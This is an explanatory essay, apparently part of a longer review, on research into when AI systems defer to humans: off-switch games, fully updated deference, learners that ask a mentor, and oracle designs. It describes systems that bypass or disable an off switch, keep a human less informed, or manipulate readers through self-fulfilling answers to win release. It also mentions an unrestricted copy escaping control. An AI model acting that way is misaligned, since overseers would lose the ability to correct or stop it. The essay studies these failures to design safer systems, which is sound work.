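The left side is the loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the gain she gives up by stopping good ones. When most actions are good, false alarms matter much more than misses. With equal stakes and *p* at 95%, it isn't worth waiting for a human who catches every bad action but stops 6% of the good ones, though it is worth waiting for one who misses nine bad actions in ten and never stops a good one.

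In the example of the office manager and her 10,000 orders, the purchasing program had reason to wait for her while she was strict only if a harmful order cost at least 55 times what a harmless one gained. Once she became less strict, she caught fewer harmful orders but wrongly stopped far fewer harmless ones, and the threshold fell to about 20. At ratios between these two, the program should therefore defer to her when she is lax but bypass her when she is strict. The calculation assumes that an order she wrongly stops is never placed. In most offices somebody would resubmit it, so false alarms would cost less and deference would be easier to justify.

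### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a particular model of human error. They call a human "noisily rational" if the chance that she allows an action is

*a*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The number β measures how unreliable she is. When β is near zero, she is almost always right, and as it grows, her decisions approach a coin toss. For any given β, she errs less often when more is at stake. If β is 5, she gets 45% of decisions wrong when the action is worth ±1, 12% when it is worth ±10, and about one in 22,000 when it is worth ±50.

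They combined this with a machine whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait then becomes

σ² E[*a*′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

where *a*′(*U*) is how steeply her chance of approval rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large if the machine is uncertain and her decisions track the value closely. The second is what her overruling would cost if she did it at random.

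Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has less incentive to defer to the toddler because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little idea whether it is doing it. They conclude that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They add that the argument concerns the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

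Few people would object to the car ignoring a toddler. But the same formula applies to the car's adult owner, and a sufficiently confident car would ignore her too. Whether that is acceptable depends on the accuracy of the car's estimates of the road and of her.

The noise model also somewhat overestimates people, since it implies that they seldom make mistakes when the stakes are high. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, though not on their own projects. Someone who clicks by reflex doesn't read closely enough to notice which requests are important. Wängberg and colleagues consider both the noise model and the bell curve unrealistic for most purposes, so they allowed for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

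A designer can give a machine more reason to defer by making it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who does this by making the machine treat evidence about a customer's preferences as noisier than it is. The machine's incentive to defer rose, but once its uncertainty exceeded what the evidence warranted, the customer got less value from it. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from, because it had to pick one to propose and the added uncertainty made it pick less well.

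### When the model of the human is wrong

The off-switch game takes the machine's beliefs about the human as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot forms these beliefs from the human's orders. She repeatedly tells the robot which of several actions to take, and it either obeys or does something else. Her preferences are modelled as weights on the features of an action, such as its price and speed. The robot estimates these weights from all her orders so far, allowing for some noise, and takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

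If the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes errs, the best possible robot does better for her than one that always obeys. It can do better only by disobeying, and it disobeys more as it learns what she wants. Eventually it follows her orders only when they are the best ones for her. A human who errs more has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but she has to wait longer for it because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

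Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong set of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots that lacked features the human cared about obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

Suppose the purchasing program's model includes only price and delivery time, and three chairs are on offer: one cheap and quick to arrive, one expensive and slow, and one exactly halfway between them on both. The manager rightly orders the middle one because it is better for people's backs. The program cannot represent that reason, and no weighting of price and speed makes that chair the single best choice, so it treats her order as a mistake and buys a different chair.

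Milli and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The robot obeys its first few orders even when its own estimate disagrees, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If its model is adequate and it uses the weights under which the order is most likely, it would almost always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

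The simulated humans in these experiments made only random errors. If a real manager always favours the supplier with the friendliest salesman, this kind of robot would mistake her systematic error for a preference. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't really noisily rational, and conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

### When each side knows something different

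So far the human has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption but kept the human perfectly rational. In their File Deletion Game, she wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that is equally likely to be of a legacy type, made for 1.0, or a modern type, made for 2.0, and only the assistant can tell which type it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

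| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she can't tell which code it has. The average payoff from letting it run the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Her answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

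Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. But when the human learns more, the best policy for the assistant can be to defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit, the assistant's best policy is always to wait, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, its best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Her better information lets the pair avoid only the worst case, but this requires the assistant to stop asking about the code that is harmless enough to run anyway.

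Letting the assistant send messages to the human also has mixed effects. If it can pass on everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. If it can send only a limited set of messages, allowing one more message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does.

These policies require the human to make inferences from the assistant's behaviour, for example that the code must be modern because the assistant asked. Garber and colleagues also analyse a human who doesn't make such inferences, and experiments on strategic thinking suggest that this is more realistic. Giving this human more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant trying to help her may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

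These results all come from small, invented, single-round games. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about, so the "best" policy may not be one she would want.

### The game with learning and with costs

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the learning step to the off-switch game. The human first sends the machine some of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The machine uses them to estimate her tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. It then compares a new recipe with her usual one and either imposes the new one, keeps the usual one, or lets her decide.

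The main result agrees with the original. The machine has no reason to bypass a rational human. If the human errs, the machine defers only if it is uncertain enough about her preferences. The same holds when she can't tell two similar options apart or has conflicting aims.

One version of their model adds a penalty for asking, which changes the result for the rational human. A machine that is certain of her tastes now never defers to her, since asking can't improve the outcome. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original results depend on feedback carrying no penalty. In the example with payoffs of plus and minus 10, a machine with 95% confidence has no reason to ask even a perfect human if the penalty is more than half a point.

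Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations comparing four ways for a machine to estimate a human's tastes from 30 noisy choices. The method that kept only the single best estimate never deferred, while the three that also tracked uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers advise against building AI systems on models that do not account for uncertainty in their estimates. The advice is sensible, though the simulations mostly confirm what the researchers had already proved. Benavoli and colleagues also treat every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too strong for many real systems. For example, a coding agent that opens a file without asking has bypassed its user on that action, but she can still stop it.

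### When there is nothing left to learn

The standard objection to this approach is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. A machine in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something about her preferences that it doesn't. But it can learn about them by watching her, and once it has learned all it can, her decision to switch it off gives it no new information. It then has no more reason to defer than a machine with a fixed goal.

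If the machine has learned her preferences correctly, this may do no harm. It is dangerous if the machine started with the wrong range of possibilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has good reason to consult people about colours but no reason to listen when they object to paperclips, because none of the preferences it considers possible would explain the objection. The purchasing program made the same mistake about the chair.

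The problem can also arise before the machine has finished learning people's preferences. If it expects to learn them later, it may do better by staying on until it has, and then acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limitation of their model. A machine with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the off switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

Making the machine permanently uncertain doesn't solve the problem. The machine has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour is evidence of what they want, but then it can learn from that evidence and eventually stop deferring.

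One reply accepts the conclusion but denies that it is a problem. Good parents don't act on everything an angry toddler says it wants, and a machine that really knew what people wanted needn't always obey them either. A machine with billions of years ahead of it would also have good reason to learn slowly and check its conclusions before doing anything drastic. This reply is persuasive if the designers have correctly specified both the range of possible preferences and how behaviour reveals them. Nobody knows how to do that, and a small mistake could leave the machine confidently pursuing the wrong goal with no one able to stop it.

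Another reply is that people know things besides their own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine could know exactly what someone values and still lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. In the File Deletion Game, for instance, the assistant knows the payoffs but sometimes waits because only the human knows which version she has. Such facts change constantly, so a system that had fully learned her preferences could still have reason to ask. But that reason weakens as systems get better access to information, and a system that can see everything the human sees loses nothing by deciding alone.

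Milli and colleagues offer more practical advice. They suggest giving the machine a richer model than it seems to need, testing whether the model fits, and having the machine obey when it doesn't. This protects against missing features that affect ordinary orders, but the test would not detect a missing feature that matters only in situations the machine hasn't met yet.

All of these replies concern a machine that keeps explicit probabilities over what people might want. Developers train a language model until it behaves well on the examples they have, without writing such probabilities into it. Many internal procedures could produce that behaviour, and only some involve uncertainty about what people want. A model that waits for permission throughout training may therefore do so for reasons unrelated to the off-switch game.

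## Asking a mentor before unfamiliar actions

The machine in the off-switch game has an estimate of how likely its action is to turn out well. A system facing an action it has never tried may have no such estimate. It could try the action to find out, but some mistakes are permanent. It could instead ask a mentor, a human mediator who shows it what to do or briefly takes over. Several groups have proved bounds on such a learner's regret (how much worse it does than some reference policy) and on the number of times it has to ask.

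### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose two suppliers each offer a purchasing program a permanent contract. One will always serve the office well and the other will ruin it. The program must sign with one of them but has no information about either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the program signs with supplier A with probability *q*, it ruins the office with probability *q* when A is the bad supplier and 1 − *q* when B is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no way of choosing is safe in both cases. Trial and error doesn't help, because the program can't undo its first choice.

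Most guarantees in learning theory don't cover irreversible mistakes. Some apply only where the learner can recover from any mistake, or where somebody resets it after each attempt. Others compare the learner only with what it could still have achieved after its past mistakes, so a learner trapped where all actions are equally bad does perfectly. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to meet such standards in general environments end up entering every trap they encounter. An agent that is sure to find the best policy in any environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) credit this result in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* to Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

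The learner therefore needs another source of knowledge. A programmer could write the knowledge down in advance, but Kosoy notes that human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. It may be easier to let the learner ask a mentor.

### A mentor who never takes a ruinous action

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every situation she never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and she takes the best long-run action with a probability above some fixed number ε. This requires so little skill that someone who chooses at random qualifies where no action is dangerous, so a learner that always asked the mentor could do badly.

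The learner works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed stretch of time.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, it goes ahead, because a mentor who never takes ruinous actions might take this one.
3. If some remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action, the learner lets her act instead and watches what she does.
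4. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

For example, the purchasing program might predict that a long contract would save money, while one of its hypotheses implies that the manager would never sign one. The program leaves the decision to her. If she signs, that hypothesis is wrong, and the program can then sign similar contracts by itself.

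Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the mentor's. If the learner plans about *h* steps ahead, its total regret grows no faster than *h*<sup>3/4</sup>, and the number of times it delegates grows like *h*<sup>1/4</sup>. If we ignore constants, a learner with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses at most 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegates 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it loses at most 1 million steps' worth and delegates 100 times, so the maximum loss falls from 10% to 1% of the total reward.

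However, the constants in the regret bound can be large. The bound grows slightly faster than the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so going from ten to a thousand makes it more than 1,000 times larger. The learner can also drop the true hypothesis by chance, after which its safety check may be wrong.

### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) lets a learner consider infinitely many world-models, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. A learner that is 95% pessimistic selects its most probable models until they account for more than 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

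A pessimistic agent like this would hardly explore, so it needs a rule for when to let the mentor act. At each step, it randomly picks one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible, which means every plan might end in disaster.

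Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the learner's models, and that real rewards never fall to zero. They prove that the learner's policy will eventually do at least as well as the mentor's, and that its chance of handing control to the mentor shrinks towards zero. They give no rate for either result, so both could take a very long time.

Their safety theorem shows that, for any event a computer can check for within set limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause it. Suppose nobody has ever wiped the office's backups. The proof relies on one of the learner's models, which matches the real world until someone wipes them, after which all rewards are zero forever. No past observation can count against this model, because its predictions so far have been identical to those of the true model.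 If the learner is pessimistic enough to keep planning for it, wiping the backups has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner will do something else or hand over to the mentor. The designers don't have to list backups among the things to protect, or even think of them.

The probability that the learner ever breaks such a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / *w*

where β is its pessimism and *w* is the probability it gave the twin at the start. If *w* is one in 10,000, being 99% sure that the learner will respect the precedent takes a pessimism of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first would help, because the learner would then begin with more confidence in the true model and its twins.

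Ebtekar and Cohen have since simplified the design. Their agent is designed to treat rewards as low as −*L*, a large negative number, as possible, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once it has been getting high rewards, it expects little gain and a possible large loss from trying anything new, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs". It hands over to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. It also hands over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn new strategies from its mentors. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *T* is the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 steps in a million.

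The Golden Handcuffs agent never causes an event before a mentor does if

*L* ≥ 2<sup>*K* + *C*</sup>

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the *L* that the theorem requires, and also doubles the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety. The agent also can't tell good novelties from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if its mentors could never achieve some excellent result, the agent may be unable to achieve it either.

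An office manager who approves orders has to recognise a harmful one when she sees it, whereas a mentor in these designs only has to avoid harm when she acts herself. Cohen and Hutter argue that someone might not realise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, yet never happen to take those actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that letting the mentor step in is the better solution if she can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the learner. Anthropic's test of permission prompts makes it seem doubtful that she can.

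### Acting alone in familiar situations

These pessimistic learners keep probabilities over whole worlds, which nobody can compute in realistic cases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead. Each situation is a point described by numbers, such as an order's price and delivery time. The learner either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's chance of surviving is the product of these chances over all the steps. The learner never observes these chances, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened.

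To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action there, then for any two situations

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

In this formula, *L* is a fixed number that limits how fast risk can change from one situation to another. Using the mentor's answer from a slightly different situation can therefore add only a little risk. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the description of the situation placed the two spots far apart.

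This assumption isn't enough by itself. The 2024 paper proves that if an algorithm asks its mentor on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. Within each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, while at the boundaries both are safe. The algorithm learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one.

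Suppose there are a million sections and 100 million steps, and the learner asks 100,000 times. It has no answer for at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 45 million wrong actions. With *L* equal to 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 4 million, so the learner's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

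This happens because the mentor's behaviour in the example follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that her policy belongs to a known class of rules that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. One version requires the class to have a finite "VC dimension", which means that beyond some number of situations, its rules can't produce every possible combination of answers. The situations also mustn't cluster too tightly. Rules of the form "buy the cheapest chair unless it costs less than some limit" are an easy class, because only the limit is unknown.

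The learner then learns to predict the mentor by asking at random moments, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before each action, it also finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor answered an "unfamiliar situation" question with that same action, and it asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one. This check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

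Under these assumptions, the 2024 paper proves that as the run gets longer, the learner's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this result from staying safe to earning reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. Its main theorem guarantees that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time. Besides the earlier assumptions, the theorem requires that similar states lead to similar consequences, that the learner sees its whole situation, and that it can measure similarity perfectly.

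The bounds are easiest to follow when a single number describes each situation. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, so the total extra risk is about 1%. Since a catastrophe could wipe out all later reward, the learner may lose about 1% of the total reward. It asks the mentor about a million questions, on 1% of the steps.

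### Why more dimensions cost so much

A learner that asks its mentor unless the situation is close to one it has already asked about needs answers from across the whole space of possible situations. If one number from 0 to 1 describes each situation, ten evenly spaced answers put every situation within 0.05 of an answer. The same spacing requires 100 answers with two numbers per situation, 1,000 with three and 10 billion with ten.

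In the 2025 theorem, regret and the number of questions both grow like *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over 100 million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 2 | 5% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 5 | 22% | 10<sup>24</sup> |
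| 10 | 43% | 10<sup>44</sup> |
| 100 | 91% | 10<sup>404</sup> |

With ten dimensions, a learner that took a billion steps a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to reach 1%. These figures are upper limits, so the algorithm could do better in practice. Plaut and colleagues also expect that an initial set of examples would help considerably, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking. But a language model typically represents text with thousands of numbers, and even if only a hundred of them mattered, the theorem would guarantee almost nothing.

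### Inheriting the mentor's risk

The regret bounds from Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with its mentor, so they can't guarantee that it will be safer than she is. Suppose each of the mentor's actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Her chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a disaster is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. A learner as safe as she is has no regret and the same 37% chance. For a 99% chance, she would have to reduce her risk to about one in a million per step.

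Over longer periods, a learner can have low regret and still be unsafe. The same mentor has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000 steps. A learner that is certain to cause a disaster has a chance of survival only 0.005 percentage points lower than hers, so its regret is very low. Plaut and colleagues recognise this problem. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

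The mentor also has to be safe in the situations where the learner asks for help. The learner asks when something is unfamiliar, and if the mentor trained it on her own routine work, the situation may be unfamiliar to her too. For example, an office manager who has bought only from local firms will eventually get few questions about them, but she may get many about customs duties. The theorems also don't account for the mentor getting out of practice as questions become rarer.

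In Kosoy's design, the learner can be much more likely than its mentor to take a ruinous action, because it treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, however rarely. If the mentor would sign a disastrous contract one time in 10,000, the check no longer rules that contract out, and a learner that wrongly thinks it profitable could sign it at the first opportunity. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because such a mentor isn't ε-sane.

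Cohen and Hutter's learner can also take an action more often than its mentor does. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the learner is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is welcome here, but if the mentor rarely does something that earns a high reward and causes harm the rewards don't reflect, the learner may do it routinely.

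A single mistake by the mentor can also remove protection, because Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that have never happened. Once she has wiped the backups by mistake, the theorem no longer rules out the learner wiping them. In the Golden Handcuffs design, protection weakens more gradually if *L* is larger than necessary. With an *L* 100 times the minimum, only mentors can cause the first nine occurrences of an event.

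Having several mentors helps performance more than safety. The Golden Handcuffs agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, but it avoids only what all its mentors avoid. If four managers would never share a customer list and a fifth would, the fifth may share it while she is in charge and set a precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that each mentor inherits the results of others' past actions. A manager who never gets the office into debt may still make mistakes when she takes over from a program that has.

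The kind of error also matters. In the work by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor follows one fixed rule, so a systematic error is part of her policy, and the learner copies it. A random error doesn't fit the model, because a mentor who answers the same question differently at different times isn't following a fixed rule. Kosoy's work and Cohen and Hutter's both allow the mentor's answers to vary, but their safety guarantees still depend on her never causing a disaster.

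### What each design requires

| Design | What the mentor must do | What else must hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy | Never take a ruinous action, and take the best action with at least a small fixed probability | The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, and one hypothesis is true |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy among the learner's models, and never cause the events that matter | The true world is among the learner's models, and the learner is pessimistic enough |
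| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the events that matter, which applies to every mentor | The true world is among the agent's models, and *L* is large enough for the event |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow one fixed rule from a known, learnable class, and be safe enough to serve as the standard | Similar situations call for similar actions, and the learner can measure similarity |

Kosoy assumes the most about the mentor's safety and the least about the mentor's skill. With a safe but mediocre mentor, the learner can eventually do about as well as the best policy. Plaut and colleagues allow an unsafe mentor, but guarantee only that the learner will be about as safe as the mentor.

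None of these designs is ready for use with current AI systems. Cohen and Hutter describe theirs as intractable except with very simple sets of models, and no computer could run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, and they cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who trained networks to be pessimistic in another context. Even then, if the agent had made a copy of itself without the handcuffs, a mentor who took control might be unable to stop the copy. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use either, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains a major open problem. Coding agents such as Claude Code do hand decisions back to people, but they rely on rules of thumb to do so.

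The theorems also assume that the mentor is available to answer before the learner acts, but the driver in the Uber crash had no time to answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add that a human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical as the number of systems grows. They study a learner that does nothing when it would otherwise ask. It starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and gradually learns how far from them it can safely use that policy. If its situations are drawn at random from the same source, its regret grows more slowly than time, but the bound again gets much worse with more dimensions. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would be better than doing nothing. The approach also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is often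 true when buying chairs but not when driving on a motorway.

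## Human operators as a system's only channel to the world

Instead of having a system learn by copying a mentor, designers can limit it to answering questions and leave any action to people. Researchers call such a system an "oracle". If the purchasing program were an oracle, it couldn't place orders or send emails. The office manager would ask it which supplier to use, read the answer on a screen, and decide whether to phone the supplier.

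A system whose only connection to the outside is its human operators can affect the world only through people who read its answers. This restricts the system more than an approval step does, because no action is waiting to run if an operator clicks "approve" without looking. But operators usually ask questions because they intend to act on the answers, so the answers can still have large effects.

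### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the program earns a reward whenever one of its forecasts comes true. It forecasts that a supplier will go bankrupt, the manager and other customers cancel their orders, and the supplier goes bankrupt. The program earns the reward, though the supplier might have survived without the forecast. If a system's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it may earn more reward by influencing those people than by answering honestly.

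Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, begin with the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the system from its restrictions, and that release would earn the system the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward would then give that answer. Nobody knows whether real readers are so easily persuaded, but a design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe with weaker systems and warier readers.

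### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Their main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The system gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually people will see it. In that case the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before they read it.
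4. Occasionally the draw "erases" the answer, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic checker waits for the real result and rewards the system for accuracy.

The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true result and *o* is the answer. *S* is a "proper scoring rule", which means that the system gets the best expected score by reporting its honest average estimate. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 costs 4 points on average, while answering 8 costs 8.

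Suppose the draw erases one answer in a hundred. The system gets no reward for the other 99, however much they influence their readers. It can be rewarded only for the erased answer, which no one reads, so only accuracy can raise its expected reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its basic profit. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of the basic figure plus 60% of the forecast, because investors and customers reacted. For a company with a basic profit of 6, two ways of rewarding the same system lead to different forecasts:

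| When the system earns reward for accuracy | Best forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only when nobody reads the forecast | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Only when people read the forecast | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The system in the second row is always right, but only because its forecast raises the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to raise the profit, but its forecast is wrong whenever people use it. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

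People sometimes want this kind of forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will help prevent them. A counterfactual oracle can describe what would go wrong if nobody received the warning. The paper also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the system's planning model, so real operators don't have to lose any.

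The original design guarantees that the system can't gain reward by influencing its readers. This guarantee assumes that erased answers stay unread, that the system receives no reward after people read an answer, and that nothing can manipulate the checker. It also assumes that people don't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would again depend on readers' reactions, in this case to the second oracle's answer.

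The design is also slow to train, because the system learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the system must answer about 100,000 questions to learn from a thousand of them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits the system to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as the names of companies. Readers see every answer, so a forecast can still be self-fulfilling. The protection comes from the list, so it depends on how well the list's writers judged which answers were safe.

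### Sealing the operator in

Some questions have no result that a machine can measure. For example, it may take a person to judge whether an argument is good. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) therefore keep a person to read the system's answer, but delay anything she might do with it until the system has its reward.

In one proposed design, an operator sits in a sealed room with a computer that runs the system. The computer prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. She can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for each remaining step. The system chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current episode.

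Suppose the office manager shuts herself in a room with the program, asks for a plan to cut furniture costs, and grades the plan before leaving to carry it out. The program's reward for that episode stays the same whether the plan saves money or bankrupts the office. Since outside events can't increase that reward, the program has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

The system still has to learn what determines its rewards, and it could get this wrong. It might believe that its reward depends on what happens outside after the operator leaves. This belief would fit the evidence as well as the truth does if the system had never been in a situation where the two predicted different rewards.

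Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by giving a lower starting probability to models that need more memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen while the door is shut should need less memory than one that tracks changes outside. If each extra unit of memory halves a model's starting probability, a model that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability.

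They prove that by making this penalty severe enough, a designer can bring the probability that the system eventually settles on harmless models as close to 1 as she likes. They also prove that it eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. Both results assume that the true world is among the system's models, and the second also assumes that the mentor's true policy is among them. The safety result needs three more assumptions:

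- No information leaves the room during an episode.
- Nobody tampers with the computer.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives the system a reason to interfere outside needs more memory than the true one.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. Cohen and colleagues offer some loose support from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better half used more memory in larger environments. The theorem also gives no date by which the system becomes safe, and no computer could run the full algorithm. The researchers argue informally that the system would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

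They also write that a human in the loop "is not a safety measure" in their design. The operator is there to grade work that no program can grade, and the safety comes from the door and the timing of the reward.

### What operators can still get wrong

Neither design ensures that operators ask good questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. A counterfactual oracle has an incentive to answer this well only if someone tests the treatment whenever the draw erases the answer. If doctors would never try it without the oracle's advice, the checker has no outcome to score the answer against.

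Operators can also misread a correct answer. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose the office manager asks one how many chairs will break next year, and its answer is 40. She buys sturdier chairs, only five break, and she wrongly concludes that the oracle is useless. The opposite mistake is to treat 40 as a forecast of what will actually happen and budget for 40 new chairs as well as the sturdier ones.

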